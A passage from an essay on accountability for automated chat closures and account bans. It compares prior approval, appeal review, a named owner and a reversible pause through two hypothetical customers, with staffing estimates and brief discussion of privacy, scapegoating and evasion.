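The roles also change. The engineer who sorted the rules alphabetically made a mistake, but the policy author wrote two conflicting rules and never specified which should prevail. The executive has more to explain than in Dana's case, because the alert would have gone to a duty manager who had left at eight. The retailer may say that it sells furniture and never expected a suicidal customer. The provider can't plausibly say it didn't expect one. It has customers in every line of business and knows that people in distress turn up in all of them, so it should have warned the retailer.

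Dana lost $240, which the refunds team can restore a week later by waiving the deadline. For Samir, the deadline hardly matters, and any repair comes too late. The retailer has his phone number from the order. Whether an employee should ever use it in such a case is a hard question, and the retailer has to settle it in advance.

A higher threshold for abuse would not reliably protect him, because he might swear more. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, uses an account suspension to explain the underlying problem. Many systems add up weighted signals and act if the total passes a threshold. Suppose four signals have equal weight: repeated flags (1.0), similarity to known abusers (0.9), the model's confidence (0.95) and a check of the context (0, because nobody has made one). The average is 0.71, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 suspends the account because the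 strong signals make up for the missing check. Lavi proposes required conditions instead. If any one of them fails, the system must not act, however strong the other signals are, and has to wait, ask for information or pass the case to a person.

For Samir, the condition would be that no self-harm flag is active. While one was active, the software could not close his chat, however much he swore. Lavi leaves open how to choose the conditions and how software should check them. This is difficult because if a classifier misses his distress, the software will treat the condition as met. But a missed flag is at least a known kind of error that people can measure, unlike the effects of alphabetical order, which nobody was measuring.

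### Four ways to arrange the decision

A company could have a person approve each closure beforehand, have a person review it on request, hold a named person responsible for the error rate, or replace the ending with a pause that the user can undo. No company seems to publish comparable figures for ended chats, so the estimates below use Anthropic's account bans in the first half of 2026 to give a rough idea of the staff time needed at a large scale. They assume that each case takes ten minutes and that every reviewer works eight hours a day on all 181 days.

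| Design | Result for Dana | Result for Samir | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | A reviewer sees the joke and leaves the chat open | A reviewer sees his distress, if anybody is on duty | About 1,300 for 11.4 million bans |
| Review after the act | She gets her refund late, if she appeals and the reviewer can waive the deadline | Comes too late | About 46 for 398,000 appeals |
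| Named owner | No direct help, but the rule improves for later customers | No direct help, but somebody has to test for cases like his | One or two, to audit 1,000 cases a month twice |
| Reversible pause | She explains the joke and carries on | Dangerous if the assistant goes silent | About 130, if one user in ten asks for a person |

With a five-day week, the company would need about 1,840 people to approve every ban and 64 to review every appeal. At an assumed $60,000 each, the larger team would cost about $110 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, since it took in more than that on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

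A better argument against universal approval is that if many bans hit fake accounts, reviewers would spend their days confirming obvious cases, and bored reviewers start to approve everything. Real abusers would also stay active while their cases waited in the queue. And people disagree about unclear cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderation on Reddit, found that human moderators sometimes disputed automated actions based on simple keywords, and suggests that disputes arise over content that needs more context or subjective interpretation. Dana's joke is that kind of content, so even a careful reviewer might have got it wrong.

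Approval makes more sense for a small class of serious decisions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. An AI agent handles the 60 per cent of requests that are harmless and reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer has to approve what the agent proposes for another 30 per cent, and the agent is not allowed to handle the rest.

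An ended chat would probably fall into Dayos's harmless group, because the user can open another one. But a retailer would be wrong to treat it as harmless if the customer's refund window closes at midnight. Whether an ending is reversible depends on what the customer was doing, so the software should check for open claims and deadlines before treating it as minor.

Review on request costs little because few people ask for it, but that also leaves most decisions unreviewed. It works only if the appeal can restore what the user lost and the reviewer has enough time, information and authority, which the Uber drivers' reviewers could not show they had.

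Naming an owner costs almost nothing and doesn't help anyone on the night their conversation is wrongly ended, but it is the only one of the four arrangements that gives someone a reason to fix the rule. If an audit finds that only 2 per cent of closures for threats involved real threats, the owner has to raise the threshold, restore the deleted sentence or defend the result to her superiors. In the other arrangements, reviewers can correct the same mistake repeatedly without anyone changing the setting that causes it.

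The pause is the best design for Dana. The assistant would tell her that her message looked like a threat and ask what she meant, while the retailer suspended her refund deadline. She would reply that she was joking and send the photo. The software could still block her from reaching staff through the chat until she answered. For Samir, a pause that leaves him with a blank screen is nearly as bad as ending the conversation, so at any sign of self-harm the assistant should keep talking and call in a person.

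These designs work best together. The retailer could make the pause its default, offer human review to anyone still locked out, require approval before it bans a customer for good, and make the head of customer support responsible for the error rates. It would need only a few reviewers, since a furniture shop closes far fewer chats than Anthropic closes accounts.

### Privacy, scapegoats and evasion

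Keeping records of closed chats means keeping what people typed when they were upset. Kun concedes that disclosure for accountability can conflict with privacy, and Samir's messages are about as private as customer data gets. But most of the decision record, including the versions, threshold, approval and tests, describes the company, which can keep that part for years without intruding on anybody. Only the text of the messages needs protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests collecting less, encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read them and for what purpose, and setting limits on storage. Deleting Dana's messages before her time to appeal runs out would mostly protect the retailer, but it could delete them after that unless she asks it to keep them.

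A named owner may become a scapegoat. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's instructions, which xAI publishes, told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that this person, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (both posts are quoted in Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change at once. As Babuschkin pointed out, publishing the instructions worked well, because users could spot the change. But blaming the newcomer's attitude doesn't explain why one employee could change the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users without a second person's approval, and the people who ran the company were accountable for that.

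A good decision record makes this kind of blame harder. The approval field for the October edit is empty, which shifts attention from the engineer to whoever let him publish alone. The owner also needs protection. She must have the power to change the threshold or switch the rule off, and the record should include requests that her superiors refused. If she asked for night staff in September and an executive said no, the executive should explain Samir's case. Customers need to be able to write to her by role and get an answer, but they don't need her name.

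Abusers will also learn from whatever the company explains. As with account bans, this justifies being brief with fraudsters more than with Dana, because someone who learns to insult a furniture shop's assistant without triggering the classifier gains very little. The retailer can reserve the threshold, the policy text and the rest of the record for a regulator or a court. The pause is easier to exploit, since anyone can claim to have been joking. The retailer could accept that claim once a month and send the next case to a person, who would see both messages and the earlier excuse.
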